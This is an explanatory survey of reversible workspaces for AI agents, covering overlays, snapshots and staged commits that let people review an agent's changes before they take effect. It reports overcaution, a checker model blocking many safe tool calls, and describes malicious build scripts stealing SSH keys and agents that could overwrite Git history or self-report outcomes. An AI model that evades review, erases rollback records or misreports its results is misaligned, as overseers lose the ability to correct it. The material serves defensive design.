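# Reversibility by design: AI agents that work on disposable copies while people approve the merge

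## Letting an agent act first and checking the result afterwards

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop, with little or no human input between calls. The tools edit files, run programs, update databases and send messages, so an agent's mistakes can destroy or expose things people care about. Some safeguards let the agent work freely on a disposable copy, or hold its actions back, and a person decides afterwards what takes effect. These safeguards build on older software, namely databases that can cancel a half-finished update and version-control programs that keep earlier states of a file.

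*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) describes a case where it matters whether a person reviews an action before or after it happens. A user asks an agent to build a program, and the agent runs `cargo build`, the usual command for programs written in Rust. The program depends on a library that someone has tampered with. During the build, a script in that library reads the user's SSH key, a secret file used to log in to other machines. It also edits the user's shell configuration, a file of commands that runs whenever the user opens a terminal. A person approving the command beforehand would see only `cargo build`, which looks harmless, but a list of changed files afterwards would show an edit far outside the project, to a file that a build has no reason to touch. The list would not show that the script had read the key, because reading a file doesn't change it.

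Real attacks have followed much the same pattern. In August 2025 attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a widely used programming tool. For four hours, anyone who installed one also ran a hidden script that searched the machine for sensitive data and uploaded what it found. Strumpflohner (2025), writing for the maintainers in *S1ngularity*, told users to check their shell configuration for added lines, such as a command that shuts the computer down. Microsoft (2026) described a later attack through 32 packages published under Red Hat's name, in which an ordinary install command again ran a malicious script.

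### Approving an action, or reviewing what it did

The language model only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, which is a structured request to do something such as run a command or write a file. A program around the model, called the harness, carries out the call and returns the result, and the model then makes its next call. A session can include hundreds of these rounds.

Most harnesses can pause at a tool call, display it and wait for the user's consent. The great advantage of this is that the user decides before anything has happened. But people who face hundreds of prompts tend to stop reading them, and even a careful reader sees only the text of the call, whose effect depends on things the text leaves out. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, illustrate this with `make clean && make`, a command for deleting old build products and recompiling the program.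 The project's Makefile determines what "clean" deletes. In one of their two example projects it removes a folder that the next build will recreate, but in the other it removes the source code and its whole recorded history.

Automatic filters that check the wording of commands also have trouble, because many different commands have the same effect. A rule that blocks `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, doesn't stop a line of Python that deletes the same file.

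With review afterwards, the person decides once the command has already run. They judge a diff, which lists the differences between the state before and after. The two `make` projects would produce very different diffs, although the commands were identical.

### Copies, boundaries and the moment of commit

Checking a result afterwards is useful only if the person can still reject it. So the agent must work on a copy rather than directly on the original files, database or system. In YoloFS, a file system built by Zhong and colleagues, the agent sees what looks like the ordinary disk, but every write goes into a separate store and the original stays unchanged. At the end, the user reviews the accumulated changes and either commits them, which applies them to the original, or aborts, which discards them. Rollback returns the copy to an earlier point and need not end the work, so the agent can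 undo one bad command, keep the good ones before it and try something else.

Most of the examples come from programming, but the scheme carries over to other work. *StagedWorkspace* (2026) applies it to office documents, with a set of accepted files, a journal of proposed operations and a diff for the reviewer.

Every such arrangement has a boundary around the state it records and can restore, and that boundary is easy to get wrong. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has permission to change an invoice's status from "pending" to "paid". When the status changes, a trigger (a stored rule that runs automatically when data change) adds a notification that nobody approved. The database reports success. A check that reads the invoice back finds the right status but misses the notification, which is in another table. Zhang and colleagues therefore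 require the system to declare in advance which tables and which routes of change it observes, and to refuse to run if it finds a route it can neither observe nor block.

The boundary also determines when an effect is committed. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) counts an effect as committed once it is durable or visible from outside and can no longer be rolled back automatically. By that definition, a file change is committed when the system copies it into the real workspace, and an email when it leaves the machine, whether or not anyone has looked at them.

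A sandbox, unlike a reversible workspace, limits what a program can touch, such as which folders it can open and which network addresses it can reach. If an agent is allowed to write only in the project folder and deletes everything there, the sandbox won't prevent the loss, but a reversible workspace would restore the files. If the agent tries to upload a file of passwords, a sandbox without network access stops the upload, while a reversible workspace on its own would not, and restoring the folder afterwards can't undo the leak.

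Chen and colleagues point out that a sandbox protects the host machine but doesn't determine which of the results inside it should be applied outside it. In practice, designers combine isolation with a way to discard unwanted results. CAPER, a system by Wu and colleagues, runs each command in an isolated container with the network switched off, and takes a snapshot of the container first so that it can undo the command's effects.

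### The argument of GoEX

Patil, Zhang and colleagues made an early, explicit case for judging outcomes in *GoEX* (2024). They call approval in advance "pre-facto validation" and review of results "post-facto validation", and argue that judging the result is much easier in many cases because approving an agent's proposal beforehand usually requires reading code, which is notoriously hard to understand. They compare it to baking, where tasting the cake is probably a better test than checking the recipe.

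Acting first has an obvious danger, and Patil and colleagues answer it with two supports. One is undo. Their program offers it in two forms, with different strengths:

- Reversal pairs each action with a second action that offsets it, such as deleting a message after posting it. The language model can write the offsetting action itself. For databases and files, the program can try the pair out first on a small mock-up in a container. Other users of a database need not wait while someone makes up their mind, but the undo is only as good as the model's guess.
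- Versioning keeps the earlier state. For a database the program leaves the update unfinished until the user accepts or cancels it, and for files it uses Git, the common version-control program. This gives a guarantee that reversal lacks, at a higher cost in computing.

The other support, damage confinement, is for actions that can't be undone. The user limits in advance the worst the agent could do, for instance by letting it read email but not send any. Patil and colleagues tie these limits to the user's tolerance for risk. A user may accept a pizza delivered to the wrong address but still not want the agent to have access to a bank account. Their crude implementation searched the user's request for the name of a service and released only the matching credentials, so a request that mentioned the chat service Slack gave the agent access only to Slack. This would keep the agent out of the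 user's bank account, but the agent could still send a wrong message on Slack.

The two forms of undo differ in when an action takes effect. With reversal, the action changes the real system before anyone checks it, so a colleague may have read a message before it disappears. With versioning, the action runs without yet changing the original. Most of the main later systems use versioning, so "afterwards" means after the action has run but before it reaches the original.

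Patil and colleagues called their advocacy of this rule "somewhat philosophical" and gave a counterexample, an audit report, where it may be better to check how the work was done than to read the finished page. Some checks in advance also take so little effort that there is little reason to skip them. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested an automatic checker on 9,930 shell commands. It caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. The checker detects bad syntax, missing programs and nonexistent options, so it would pass `cargo build`, which has none of these faults.

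The GoEX paper presented a design and a working program but did not measure how well people judge either commands or results, so its central claim was a plausible hypothesis. Wu and colleagues have since come close to testing it, though with a language model as the judge instead of a person. They built 102 tasks in which a tool does what the user asked but also secretly deletes or overwrites another file. Each task had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. The table gives the share of dangerous tasks that ended in damage and the share of safe twins in which the judge wrongly blocked the command.

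| What the judging model had in front of it | Damage | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The request, the dialogue and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus a report of the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

When the judge had to predict a command's effects, it was safe because it treated nearly every command as suspect. Seeing the actual effects let it tell a dangerous command from its safe twin, as the GoEX argument would suggest. When a weaker model in the same role saw the effects, the share of safe twins it blocked fell from 53.9% to 4.9%, but damage rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. Outcomes may be easier to judge than proposals, but a poor judge can still approve harmful ones.

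The evidence is thinner for human judges. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers rule on 960 requests from an agent. Volunteers who saw an ordinary approval prompt let through 55.0% of the unsafe requests, compared with 24.2% for those who saw the request's combined consequence spelled out. The volunteers still decided before the action, based on a statement of what it would do, so the result is evidence about the value of showing people consequences and only indirect evidence about the value of waiting for those consequences to occur.

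### Three conditions

The method works only if any harm stays inside the boundary, someone notices it before commit, and the agent cannot commit changes itself.

The `cargo build` case only partly meets the boundary condition. The edited shell configuration is inside the boundary, so an abort discards the edit. But once a program has read the SSH key and sent it somewhere, discarding the copy doesn't undo the leak. For effects it cannot undo, YoloFS falls back on gating, which blocks an action until a rule or a person allows it. When the script tries to open the key, the file system holds the attempt and shows the user the path and the operation. Users must therefore still approve some actions in advance, but they are asked about a named file, which they can judge, rather than an opaque command.

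Either the agent or the user may have to notice the damage. Zhong and colleagues gave an agent 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. After each command, the agent received a summary of the changed files, with no hint to look for trouble. It recognised the damage and rolled back in eight projects, but accepted the changes in the other three. In one of those three, a deployment script had copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the old one, which the agent took for normal deployment. The original files were unharmed because the changes were still waiting for the user's review, but the experiment did not test whether a user would have caught the damage.

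Wu and colleagues, whose 102 tasks extend these projects, also ran a version of the YoloFS interface on those tasks with a different model as the agent. The agent rolled something back in 66 runs, and 3 of those ended in damage. It rolled nothing back in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in damage. Overall, 35.3% of runs ended in damage that the agent would have handed to a person, who would then have had to catch it.

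If an agent could commit its own work, those accepted mistakes would become real ones. YoloFS guards against this in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which identifies processes on the agent's side and blocks them from committing or changing permissions. Ordinary Git gives no such protection. It stores its history in a folder inside the project, so an agent with write access there can delete or overwrite the record needed for a rollback. Zhang and colleagues extend the principle to evidence. Their system doesn't let the agent define which outcome counts as approved or report which outcome occurred, because either would make the check depend on the agent's own word.

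### Four mechanisms

Designers have four main ways of keeping an agent's work provisional. A copy-on-write overlay places a writable layer over the unchanged original and duplicates only the files that the agent changes. A snapshot saves the state of files, and sometimes of running programs, so that the system can return to it. Branches and patches keep the agent's versions separate until a person reviews them and merges them into the original, which may have changed in the meantime. Transactional staging holds database updates, messages, payments and other outgoing actions until someone releases or cancels them.

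## Copy-on-write overlays that divert an agent's writes

A copy-on-write overlay has two layers. The lower layer is the original, which the agent can read but not change. The upper layer starts empty and receives everything the agent writes. The agent works in a merged view of the two, which looks like an ordinary set of folders.

Linux includes a general-purpose overlay, OverlayFS, which container software such as Docker has long used. In *Overlay Filesystem*, Brown compares using it to copying the whole original into the upper folder and working there, except that OverlayFS copies each file only when a program is about to change it.

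### Reading, writing, deleting and renaming

When a program reads a file, the overlay looks in the upper layer first and falls back on the original if it finds nothing there. The first time a program opens an original file for writing, the overlay copies the file to the upper layer and sends the write to the copy. From then on, every read and write of that file goes to the copy. New files go into the upper layer. When a program deletes an original file, the overlay leaves the file unchanged and hides it by putting a marker called a whiteout in the upper layer.

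Suppose a project contains two files, `notes.txt` and `old.txt`, and a folder `photos` with two pictures. The agent adds a line to `notes.txt`, deletes `old.txt` and renames `photos` to `archive`. With OverlayFS's default settings, the layers change as follows.

| Step | Original | Upper layer | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | `notes.txt`, `old.txt`, `photos` (2 pictures) | Empty | `notes.txt`, `old.txt`, `photos` (2 pictures) |
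| Edit `notes.txt` | Same as at the start | Edited copy of `notes.txt` | `notes.txt` (edited), `old.txt`, `photos` (2 pictures) |
| Delete `old.txt` | Same as at the start | Edited copy of `notes.txt`; whiteout for `old.txt` | `notes.txt` (edited), `photos` (2 pictures) |
| Rename `photos` to `archive` | Same as at the start | Edited copy of `notes.txt`; whiteouts for `old.txt` and `photos`; `archive` with full copies of both pictures | `notes.txt` (edited), `archive` (2 pictures) |

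The rename requires a surprising amount of copying. OverlayFS keeps each changed file in the upper layer at the path where the agent sees it, so a picture can appear in `archive` only if the upper layer has a file at that path. OverlayFS can't move the original there without changing it, so to rename a single file, it copies the whole file up, moves the copy to the new name and leaves a whiteout at the old one.

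By default, OverlayFS doesn't rename folders and instead returns the error that programs get when they try to move something between disks. The standard `mv` command then copies the folder and its contents and deletes the original, so renaming a 50 GB folder writes 50 GB even though no file's contents have changed. Brown describes an option called `redirect_dir` that records a pointer to the folder's old location instead, but Zhong and colleagues point out that it is off by default and doesn't help with single files.

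The user can abort by deleting the upper layer. To commit, a program has to apply the layer's changes to the original. In the example, it would replace `notes.txt`, delete `old.txt`, install `archive` and delete `photos`. YoloFS's *Design and implementation* lists OverlayFS's lack of a commit step among the differences between the two systems. Anyone who builds a review process on OverlayFS therefore has to write that step themselves.

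### One-way isolation

Overlays for untrusted software long predate language-model agents. *Isolated program execution* (Liang, Venkatakrishnan and Sekar, 2003) presented Alcatraz, a Linux tool for running untrusted downloaded programs. Alcatraz intercepted a program's file operations and diverted every change to a "modification cache" that other programs couldn't see. When the program finished, the user got a short summary of the modified files, could open them in the usual viewers, and then chose whether to commit or discard the changes.

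*One-way Isolation* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2005) presents a second version, based on the principle in its title. Liu and others had proposed that principle earlier for containing programs that an attacker may have taken over. A program inside the isolated environment can read the host computer freely, but its writes stay inside. A virtual machine normally isolates in both directions, so someone must first recreate the user's files, settings and libraries inside it. With one-way isolation, the program can use the real ones, so it should behave as it would outside.

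Sun and colleagues refused operations only when they couldn't divert them. They considered refusing all writes, which is easier to implement, but most programs of any complexity fail if they can't read back the files they write. They also copied whole files instead of just the changed parts, because each file system arranges a file's contents differently and they wanted the overlay to work on top of any of them.

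The 2003 version ran as an ordinary program and needed no administrator rights, but it was slow and handled folders and file permissions imperfectly. Sun and colleagues moved the overlay into the kernel. Liang, Sun and colleagues compared the two versions in *Alcatraz* (2009). The kernel version slowed test programs by roughly 2% to 18%, and the older one by roughly 30% to 80%.

They also compared two ways of committing. One logs everything the program did and repeats it on the original, and the other applies only the net result. In one test, a program created 1,515 files and then deleted them all. Repeating the log took 225 seconds, while applying the net result took 0.07 seconds because there was almost nothing to apply.

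Two of their trials, one involving an attack and the other an honest mistake, resemble situations people now face with agents. In the first, they altered a free photo-album program so that it also added a key to the file that controls who can log in to the user's account. The change was easy to spot in the summary, and they aborted the run. In the second, they installed a web browser but gave the wrong destination, `/usr/bin`, a folder that holds system programs. The summary showed many new files there, so they discarded the installation and ran it again with the right folder. However, Liang and colleagues had planted the extra key themselves before spotting it, and they admit that deciding what to commit takes "some systems expertise".

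They also ran the reviewer's tools outside the isolated environment, with read-only access to the files inside it. Otherwise, an untrusted program could edit the shell's startup file so that a familiar command, such as the one that compares two files, runs a fake version that shows the user nothing suspicious.

Sun and colleagues aimed only for integrity, meaning that the program can't alter the host. They did not try to keep the host's data secret from the program, which an overlay can do only if it also restricts reads.

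### AgentFS: the upper layer as a database

AgentFS, made by the database company Turso, applies this scheme to coding agents. Turso's *Copy-on-Write Overlays* says that reads, writes and deletions follow the steps above, but the upper layer is a SQLite database stored in a single file. One table lists files and folders, and another holds file contents in blocks. To abort, the user deletes the database file. A user can also start two sessions on the same project, let an agent try a different approach in each, and compare the two sets of changes.

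In an example from Turso's *AgentFS with copy-on-write overlay filesystem*, a user starts the coding agent Claude Code inside an AgentFS session and tells it to delete the project's `README.md`. The agent does so and reports that the file is gone. Running Git in an ordinary terminal shows no change to the project, while running it in another terminal that has joined the session shows the file as deleted.

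Joining the session is convenient, but the reviewer's tools then run in the environment that Liang and colleagues warned about. Git reads some settings from the project folder, and those settings can name programs for Git to run. If the agent, or a malicious package it installed, has changed them, the reviewer may run those programs just by using Git to check what changed. The `agentfs diff` command in AgentFS lists a session's changes from outside the session.

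On Linux, AgentFS runs as an ordinary program, and the kernel forwards each file operation to it through FUSE. On macOS, FUSE needs an extra kernel extension that system updates can break, so AgentFS instead runs a small network file server on the same machine and connects the project folder to it.

Turso tells users who like the result to apply the changes "manually or via script". This leaves the decision with a person, but applying the changes is easy to get wrong. For example, a script that copies only new and edited files would fail to remove the files that the agent deleted.

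AgentFS copies a whole file to the upper layer on the first write, so adding one line to a 1 GB file would take up about 1 GB there. Turso estimates that a 10 GB project with 1 MB of changes takes up only about 1 MB in the upper layer, which is right if the changed files are small.

### YoloFS: contents apart from paths

Zhong and colleagues designed YoloFS to avoid the copying that makes renames slow. Their solution was to stop arranging the stored files in the same folders that the agent sees. YoloFS uses three structures instead:

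- The flat file store is a single folder with the contents of every file that the agent has created or changed. Each file has a number instead of a name.
- The override tree, which the kernel keeps in memory, lists the paths that differ from the original. A path can lead to a numbered file in the store, to a location in the original, or to nothing, which means that the agent deleted it.
- The journal is a file on disk to which the kernel adds a record whenever the override tree changes.

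The three changes from the earlier example would look like this in YoloFS.

| Step | File store | Override tree | New journal record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit `notes.txt` | File 1, the edited copy | `notes.txt` leads to file 1 | Stage `notes.txt` as file 1 |
| Delete `old.txt` | File 1 | Also: `old.txt` leads to nothing | Delete `old.txt` |
| Rename `photos` to `archive` | File 1 | Also: `photos` leads to nothing; `archive` leads to the original `photos` | Rename `photos` to `archive` |

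The rename copies no pictures, however large the folder is. YoloFS still copies a whole file when a program first opens it for editing, unless the program immediately empties the file and rewrites it.

When the agent finishes, a command-line program replays the journal to rebuild the override tree. It then compares each path in the tree with the original and lists the files that the agent added, modified, deleted or renamed. The user can commit the changes, abort them or leave them for later. An abort clears the tree, the store and the journal.

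A commit applies the final state of each path to the original, much as the later Alcatraz did, rather than repeating the agent's steps. It installs the numbered files, moves renamed items and removes deleted ones. If the agent has swapped the names of two files, moving the first into place would overwrite the second, so the program first moves both to temporary names.

The journal and the file store are on disk, so after a crash the program can replay the journal and give the kernel the same override tree. The journal also records blocked accesses and holds the markers that YoloFS uses for snapshots.

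### How much an overlay slows the work

Zhong and colleagues measured how fast a single thread could read and write a 1 GB file in 4 KB requests. They used a 16-core AMD server with 128 GB of memory and a SATA solid-state drive, running Ubuntu 24.04 with Linux 6.8. The baseline was Ext4, a standard Linux file system. BranchFS is a FUSE-based research overlay for agents. "Cold" reads come from the drive and "warm" reads from memory.

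| Test | Ext4 (GB per second) | YoloFS | OverlayFS | BranchFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential read, cold | 0.5 | 0% | +1% | −3% |
| Sequential read, warm | 2.5 | +1% | −23% | −62% |
| Sequential write | 0.9 | −2% | −15% | −85% |
| Random read, cold | 0.03 | −2% | 0% | −17% |
| Random read, warm | 2.3 | 0% | −19% | −93% |
| Random write | 0.8 | −1% | −12% | −84% |

The drive limits the speed of cold reads, so the choice of overlay makes little difference, except for BranchFS on random reads. Warm reads and writes show the overhead of the overlay software itself. YoloFS's differences from Ext4 are no larger than the variation in the Ext4 measurements. But the file was already in the upper layer before each test, so the figures exclude the time needed to copy it there. Zhong and colleagues didn't include AgentFS. It also uses FUSE on Linux, but that alone doesn't mean it is as slow as BranchFS.

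In a test closer to real work, they built the Linux kernel, applied a series of patches with a rebuild after each, and committed all the changes at the end. YoloFS took as long as Ext4, plus 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files. OverlayFS was 18% slower than YoloFS, partly because they had to remount it for every snapshot, so a plain overlay with one layer would probably do somewhat better. BranchFS added more than two minutes to a build that normally takes 20 seconds, and then a bug stopped it from going further.

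Zhong and colleagues tested their own system, and on only one machine, but their results suggest that overlays are fast enough for agents, at least when the overlay is in the kernel. A few seconds at the end of a session is little compared with the time the model spends producing its answers.

### What the reviewer gains

Programs change files through the file system, so an overlay lists each change whatever command caused it. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a script that added an attacker's key to the login file, deleted the system's audit log and replaced the shell's startup file with itself. The review shows these effects in three lines.

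The list includes only changes to files that the overlay covers. Zhong and colleagues collected public reports of agents misusing files, and in 42% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks, the harm reached beyond the project folder. They therefore put YoloFS over the whole file system and start each of the agent's commands with the overlay as its root folder, the highest folder the command can access, so the agent has no path to the original files. The kernel also uses this root folder to recognise the agent's processes and block them from committing.

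AgentFS covers only the project folder and makes almost everything else read-only. In the earlier example, a tampered library edits the user's shell configuration during `cargo build`. YoloFS would divert the edit and show it at the review if the user had allowed access to that file. AgentFS would refuse the edit, which protects the file just as well. But the refusal may also break a legitimate installer that needs to change the same file, and the attempt would not appear among the session's changes. Sun and colleagues faced the same choice between refusing and diverting in 2005.

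A list of net changes is practical to read because it is much shorter than a record of everything that happened, but it omits intermediate steps. A program could copy a password into a temporary file, upload it and delete the file, and the list would show no change. The list can also be too long to review. A commit of 100,000 files, as in the kernel test, is far more than anyone can inspect one by one. Alcatraz partly addressed this by letting users export selected files to a separate folder without committing the rest.

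How an overlay records renames also affects the review. YoloFS reports a renamed folder as a rename. AgentFS records a renamed file as a deletion and a creation, so a reviewer may have to work out that a long list of deletions and additions is only a reorganisation, and could miss a real deletion among them.

A program can be unsafe even if its list of changes looks harmless. Liang and colleagues warned that a malicious program can detect the isolated environment and behave well inside it, and advised users never to run an untrusted program outside it. This advice is hard to follow with a coding agent, because its output is often a program the user wants to run on the real system.

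### Where overlays fail

The simplest failure is a write that bypasses the overlay. When AgentFS starts, it prints the folders the agent can write to. In Turso's example, only the project folder is copy-on-write. The agent can also write directly to `~/.claude`, `~/.local` and `~/.npm` in the user's home folder, and to `/tmp`, the system's temporary folder. AgentFS leaves these open because the agent and its tools need them to work. But `~/.local` often holds programs the user has installed, and `~/.claude` holds Claude Code's settings. A bad write to either takes effect immediately, doesn't appear in the session's changes and remains after the user deletes the session.

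Remote storage is a harder case. An overlay can cover a home folder that is on a network server but appears as an ordinary folder, because the writes still pass through the file system on the user's machine. Liang and colleagues counted this as an advantage over virtual machines, where changes to such a folder would escape isolation. Brown notes that NFS, a common way of sharing folders over a network, lacks features that OverlayFS needs for its upper layer, so the changes have to go to other storage, such as a local disk. Someone else is also more likely to change a shared original while the agent is working, and OverlayFS doesn't guarantee sensible results if that happens.

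Agents often reach remote storage without using the file system. They push code to a server, send commands to a database or delete files from a cloud storage account. A file overlay doesn't divert these network requests.

An overlay also shares the physical disk with the original. A runaway program can fill the disk by writing to the upper layer, and other programs on the machine will then fail even though none of their files have changed. Liang and colleagues suggested limiting the size of the upper layer.

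An overlay's single upper layer holds the combined result of the whole session. If an agent runs 40 commands and the review shows that a settings file is missing, the layer doesn't show which command removed it. To undo only that command, the user has to work out its effects and reverse them by hand. OverlayFS users can avoid this by freezing the layer after each command and stacking a new one on top, but each file lookup may then have to search the whole stack. In Zhong and colleagues' test, this stopped working at about 50 layers because the list of folders had grown longer than the kernel accepts. YoloFS instead marks the end of each command in its journal, and the kernel still has only one tree to search.

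## Snapshots that return files, processes and the agent to an earlier state

A system can undo one command out of forty by returning to a snapshot, or checkpoint, saved just before that command ran. Besides files, a snapshot may hold running programs and their memory, or the agent's context, which is the text the model receives at each step (the task, the earlier tool calls and their results).

Restoring the files, the processes or the agent without the others causes problems. Suppose a project's settings file sets a web server's port, the number other programs use to reach it, to 8000. The agent changes the port to 9000 in the file, restarts the server, and then goes back to a snapshot from before the change.

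| What the system restores | Port in the settings file | Port the server is using | Port in the agent's context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 8000 | 9000 | 9000 |
| Processes only | 9000 | 8000 | 9000 |
| Context only | 9000 | 9000 | 8000 |
| All three | 8000 | 8000 | 8000 |

If a snapshot restores only the files, the agent carries on as if its edit still existed. Everything seems to work until the server restarts and moves to port 8000, where the agent won't look for it. If the snapshot restores only the agent's context, the agent tries port 8000, gets no answer and may start repairing a working server.

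Widely used tools have this problem. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that the coding agents SWE-agent and OpenHands reset a project's files with Git but don't restore running processes. LangGraph, a popular toolkit for building agents, saves the agent's own progress but can't undo what its commands did to the machine. Without a saved copy of a process, the only way to recover it is to start again and repeat every earlier command. In the paper's tests, this took an average of 14.2 seconds per restore, and copying the files back took only 4% of that time.

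### Saving only what has changed

The simplest way to take a snapshot is to copy everything. The prototype in Yan's *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) does this for a project's files. It runs harmless commands directly, blocks known destructive ones, and copies the whole workspace before running any other command. It restores the copy if the command ends with an error and deletes the copy if the command succeeds.

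The prototype recovered from all 20 failures that Yan induced. With a 250 MB workspace, installing a Python package took 6.51 seconds instead of 4.69. Yan gives the overhead as 14.5%, but these timings put it at 39%. Most of the extra time is spent copying, so a larger workspace would take longer. The rollback rule is a more serious weakness. If a script deletes the source code and then reports success, the prototype treats the run as successful and discards the only copy that could restore the code.

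Most of this copying is unnecessary, because an agent changes little at each step. Dong and colleagues measured agents that were repairing code and found that, on average, a step changed 12.2% of the process memory and about 0.005% of the file data. Their system, DeltaBox, therefore saves only the changes.

DeltaBox snapshots files with an extended version of OverlayFS, which can freeze the current upper layer and put an empty one on top while programs keep running with their files open. To restore an earlier state, it switches back to that state's layers, which takes about 0.2 milliseconds. The underlying storage can share parts of files, so editing a large file duplicates only the 4 KB blocks that change.

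YoloFS gets the same result without stacking layers. It gives each stored file a generation number and raises the current generation number after every command. When a command opens a file from an earlier generation for writing, YoloFS makes a new copy and keeps the old one. To return to an earlier point, a program replays the relevant part of the journal, as it does after a crash. Zhong and colleagues call this "travel" and designed it to keep the steps the agent abandons. An agent that went back by mistake can therefore return to the later state, and the user can see what the agent tried and dropped.

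Running programs are harder to save. CRIU, a standard Linux tool, writes a program's memory to disk and can later restore the program from it. The kernel marks each page (a small block of memory) when a program writes to it, so CRIU can save only the pages that have changed since the last snapshot. After a restore, however, every page is marked, so the next snapshot has to save them all. This slows down an agent that often returns to earlier states. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) clears the marks just before the restored program resumes. For a program using 8 GB of memory, this made the first snapshot after a rollback 11 times faster.

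DeltaBox uses an even faster method. At each snapshot, the agent's process duplicates itself and DeltaBox freezes the duplicate. The two share memory until one changes a page, so duplication takes only milliseconds. To restore a snapshot, DeltaBox stops the current process and duplicates the frozen one. But frozen processes occupy memory, and when DeltaBox kept all of them, memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 snapshots. It can therefore discard some and restore from a CRIU copy that it saves to disk in the background.

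The files and the memory must also come from the same moment, or a restored program may have a file open that the restored disk doesn't contain. DeltaBox and Planarian both take snapshots between tool calls, when no command is half finished. When they roll back, they restore the files before resuming any program.

### What snapshots cost

Guo and colleagues recorded the tool calls of several agents and replayed them with and without snapshots, so that differences in the model's choices couldn't affect the timings. Planarian took a snapshot after every call. On nine system-administration tasks from the benchmark Terminal-Bench, it added 1% to the completion time, while full snapshots added 20%. On 16 tasks that involved building and configuring software, Planarian added less than 3% and full snapshots added 59%.

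These percentages are low partly because language models are slow. Planarian takes snapshots while the agent waits for the model's next response, so the user rarely notices the delay. If a harness sends several tool calls in a row, or the model answers faster, less of the snapshot work fits into that wait and the delay is more noticeable.

Dong and colleagues compared DeltaBox with other systems that save both files and processes. E2B and CubeSandbox save a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The table gives average times in milliseconds.

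| System | Save | Restore |
|---|---|---|
| E2B | 1,072 | 425 |
| CubeSandbox | 840 | 644 |
| CRIU with copied files | 568 | 610 |
| DeltaBox | 10.8 | 1.9 |

When DeltaBox has discarded the frozen process and must use the copy on disk, a restore takes 9.3 milliseconds.

The agents in this test tried several approaches and returned to the most promising. A typical run had about 26 saves and 28 restores. Snapshots made runs 64% to 86% longer on E2B and only 1% to 2% longer on DeltaBox, and they roughly doubled the length of some runs on CubeSandbox. A half-second restore is fast enough for someone who wants to undo one or two mistakes in a session. Slow saves matter more than slow restores, because no one can predict which step will go wrong and the system has to save throughout the session. A one-second pause to save after each of 300 tool calls adds five minutes.

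Designers can also skip unnecessary snapshots. In Dong and colleagues' runs, 77% of the snapshots followed commands that only read or searched files. DeltaBox can skip these and rerun the command if the agent returns to that point. Crab, another snapshot system for agents, monitors each command's effects on the operating system to determine when to save.

DeltaBox is fast partly because the only files it restores are those in the task's own project folder. If an agent damages a system folder elsewhere in the virtual machine, the damage remains after a rollback.

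### Rewinding the agent's context

Rewinding the context is easy because it is only text, but it erases whatever the agent learned from its mistake. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by letting the agent send a note back to its earlier self. The paper defines a checkpoint as a pair, *d*ₜ = (*c*ₜ, *s*ₜ), where *c*ₜ is the agent's context and *s*ₜ is the state of the workspace files at step *t*. The program records a pair just before each model response.

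A rewind has four steps:

1. The agent asks for a list of earlier checkpoints, with a summary of what it did after each one.
2. It chooses a checkpoint and writes a note on what it has learned, such as which approach failed and why.
3. The program ends the session, restores the files, and cuts the context back to the same point.
4. The program adds this note and any from earlier rewinds to the restored context, and the model continues from there.

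The program reads the earlier model responses and tool results from its log instead of running the commands again, so their effects don't occur twice.

Zhuang and colleagues tested this on MettleBench, their own set of 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 hidden requirements. Whenever the agent submitted its work, a program described the first requirement the work didn't meet. A run ended in failure if the agent failed the same requirement five times in a row. They compared rewinding with continuing from the current state and with restarting in a fresh workspace with a record of earlier failures. They also ran all three strategies on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which other researchers had built. The table shows the share of tasks that the agents completed.

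| Strategy | MettleBench, GPT-5.4 | MettleBench, GPT-5.4 mini | Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 62.2% | 33.7% | 78.7% |
| Restart with a record of failures | 78.0% | 43.1% | 70.8% |
| Rewind | 87.8% | 51.2% | 83.1% |

One task shows how the strategies differ. The agent had to repair Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, and then catalogue a set of images without altering six deliberately malformed test files. The agent had trouble with the catalogue under all three strategies.

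- The agent that continued repaired the library, but then ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six files with valid images. It made new malformed files, but they didn't match the originals, and it finished with 9 of the 10 requirements.
- The agent that restarted got the original files back each time but lost its finished repairs. After 26 restarts it ended with 8 of the 10.
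- The agent that could rewind made the same mistake with the setting, returned to the moment before it ran the catalogue program, and kept its repairs. Its note warned about the setting, and it met all 10 requirements.

Rewinding came first in every comparison, but MettleBench favours it because many of the benchmark's tasks involve operations that ordinary tools can't reverse. On Terminal-Bench, rewinding completed only about four more of the 89 tasks than continuing did. With the smaller model, the difference in completed tasks between rewinding and restarting was not statistically significant.

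Zhuang and colleagues also tested approval in advance. A small language model checked each tool call and blocked those it classified as unsafe, while the agent otherwise ran as usual. With GPT-5.4, the share of completed tasks fell from 62.2% to 34.1%. The drop shows how much useful work a poor checker can block, though a better one would presumably block less.

They then removed parts of the rewind to see which ones mattered. When the program restored the context but not the files, GPT-5.4 completed only 43.9% of the tasks, far fewer than the agents that never went back. As in the "context only" row of the port example, the agent works from a description of files that no longer exist in that form. Restoring the files but keeping the whole context gave 65.9%. Restoring both without the notes gave 51.2%; without them, the agent forgets its failed attempt and is likely to repeat it.

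Guo and colleagues' Planarian instead keeps the whole context after a rollback and adds a message that explains what happened and describes the restored state. They want the agent to remember its failed attempts, and they don't want to interfere with how a harness manages its own context. Zhuang and colleagues' figures suggest that a short note works better than the full record of a failed attempt, but they didn't test the full record together with a description of the restored state, as in Planarian.

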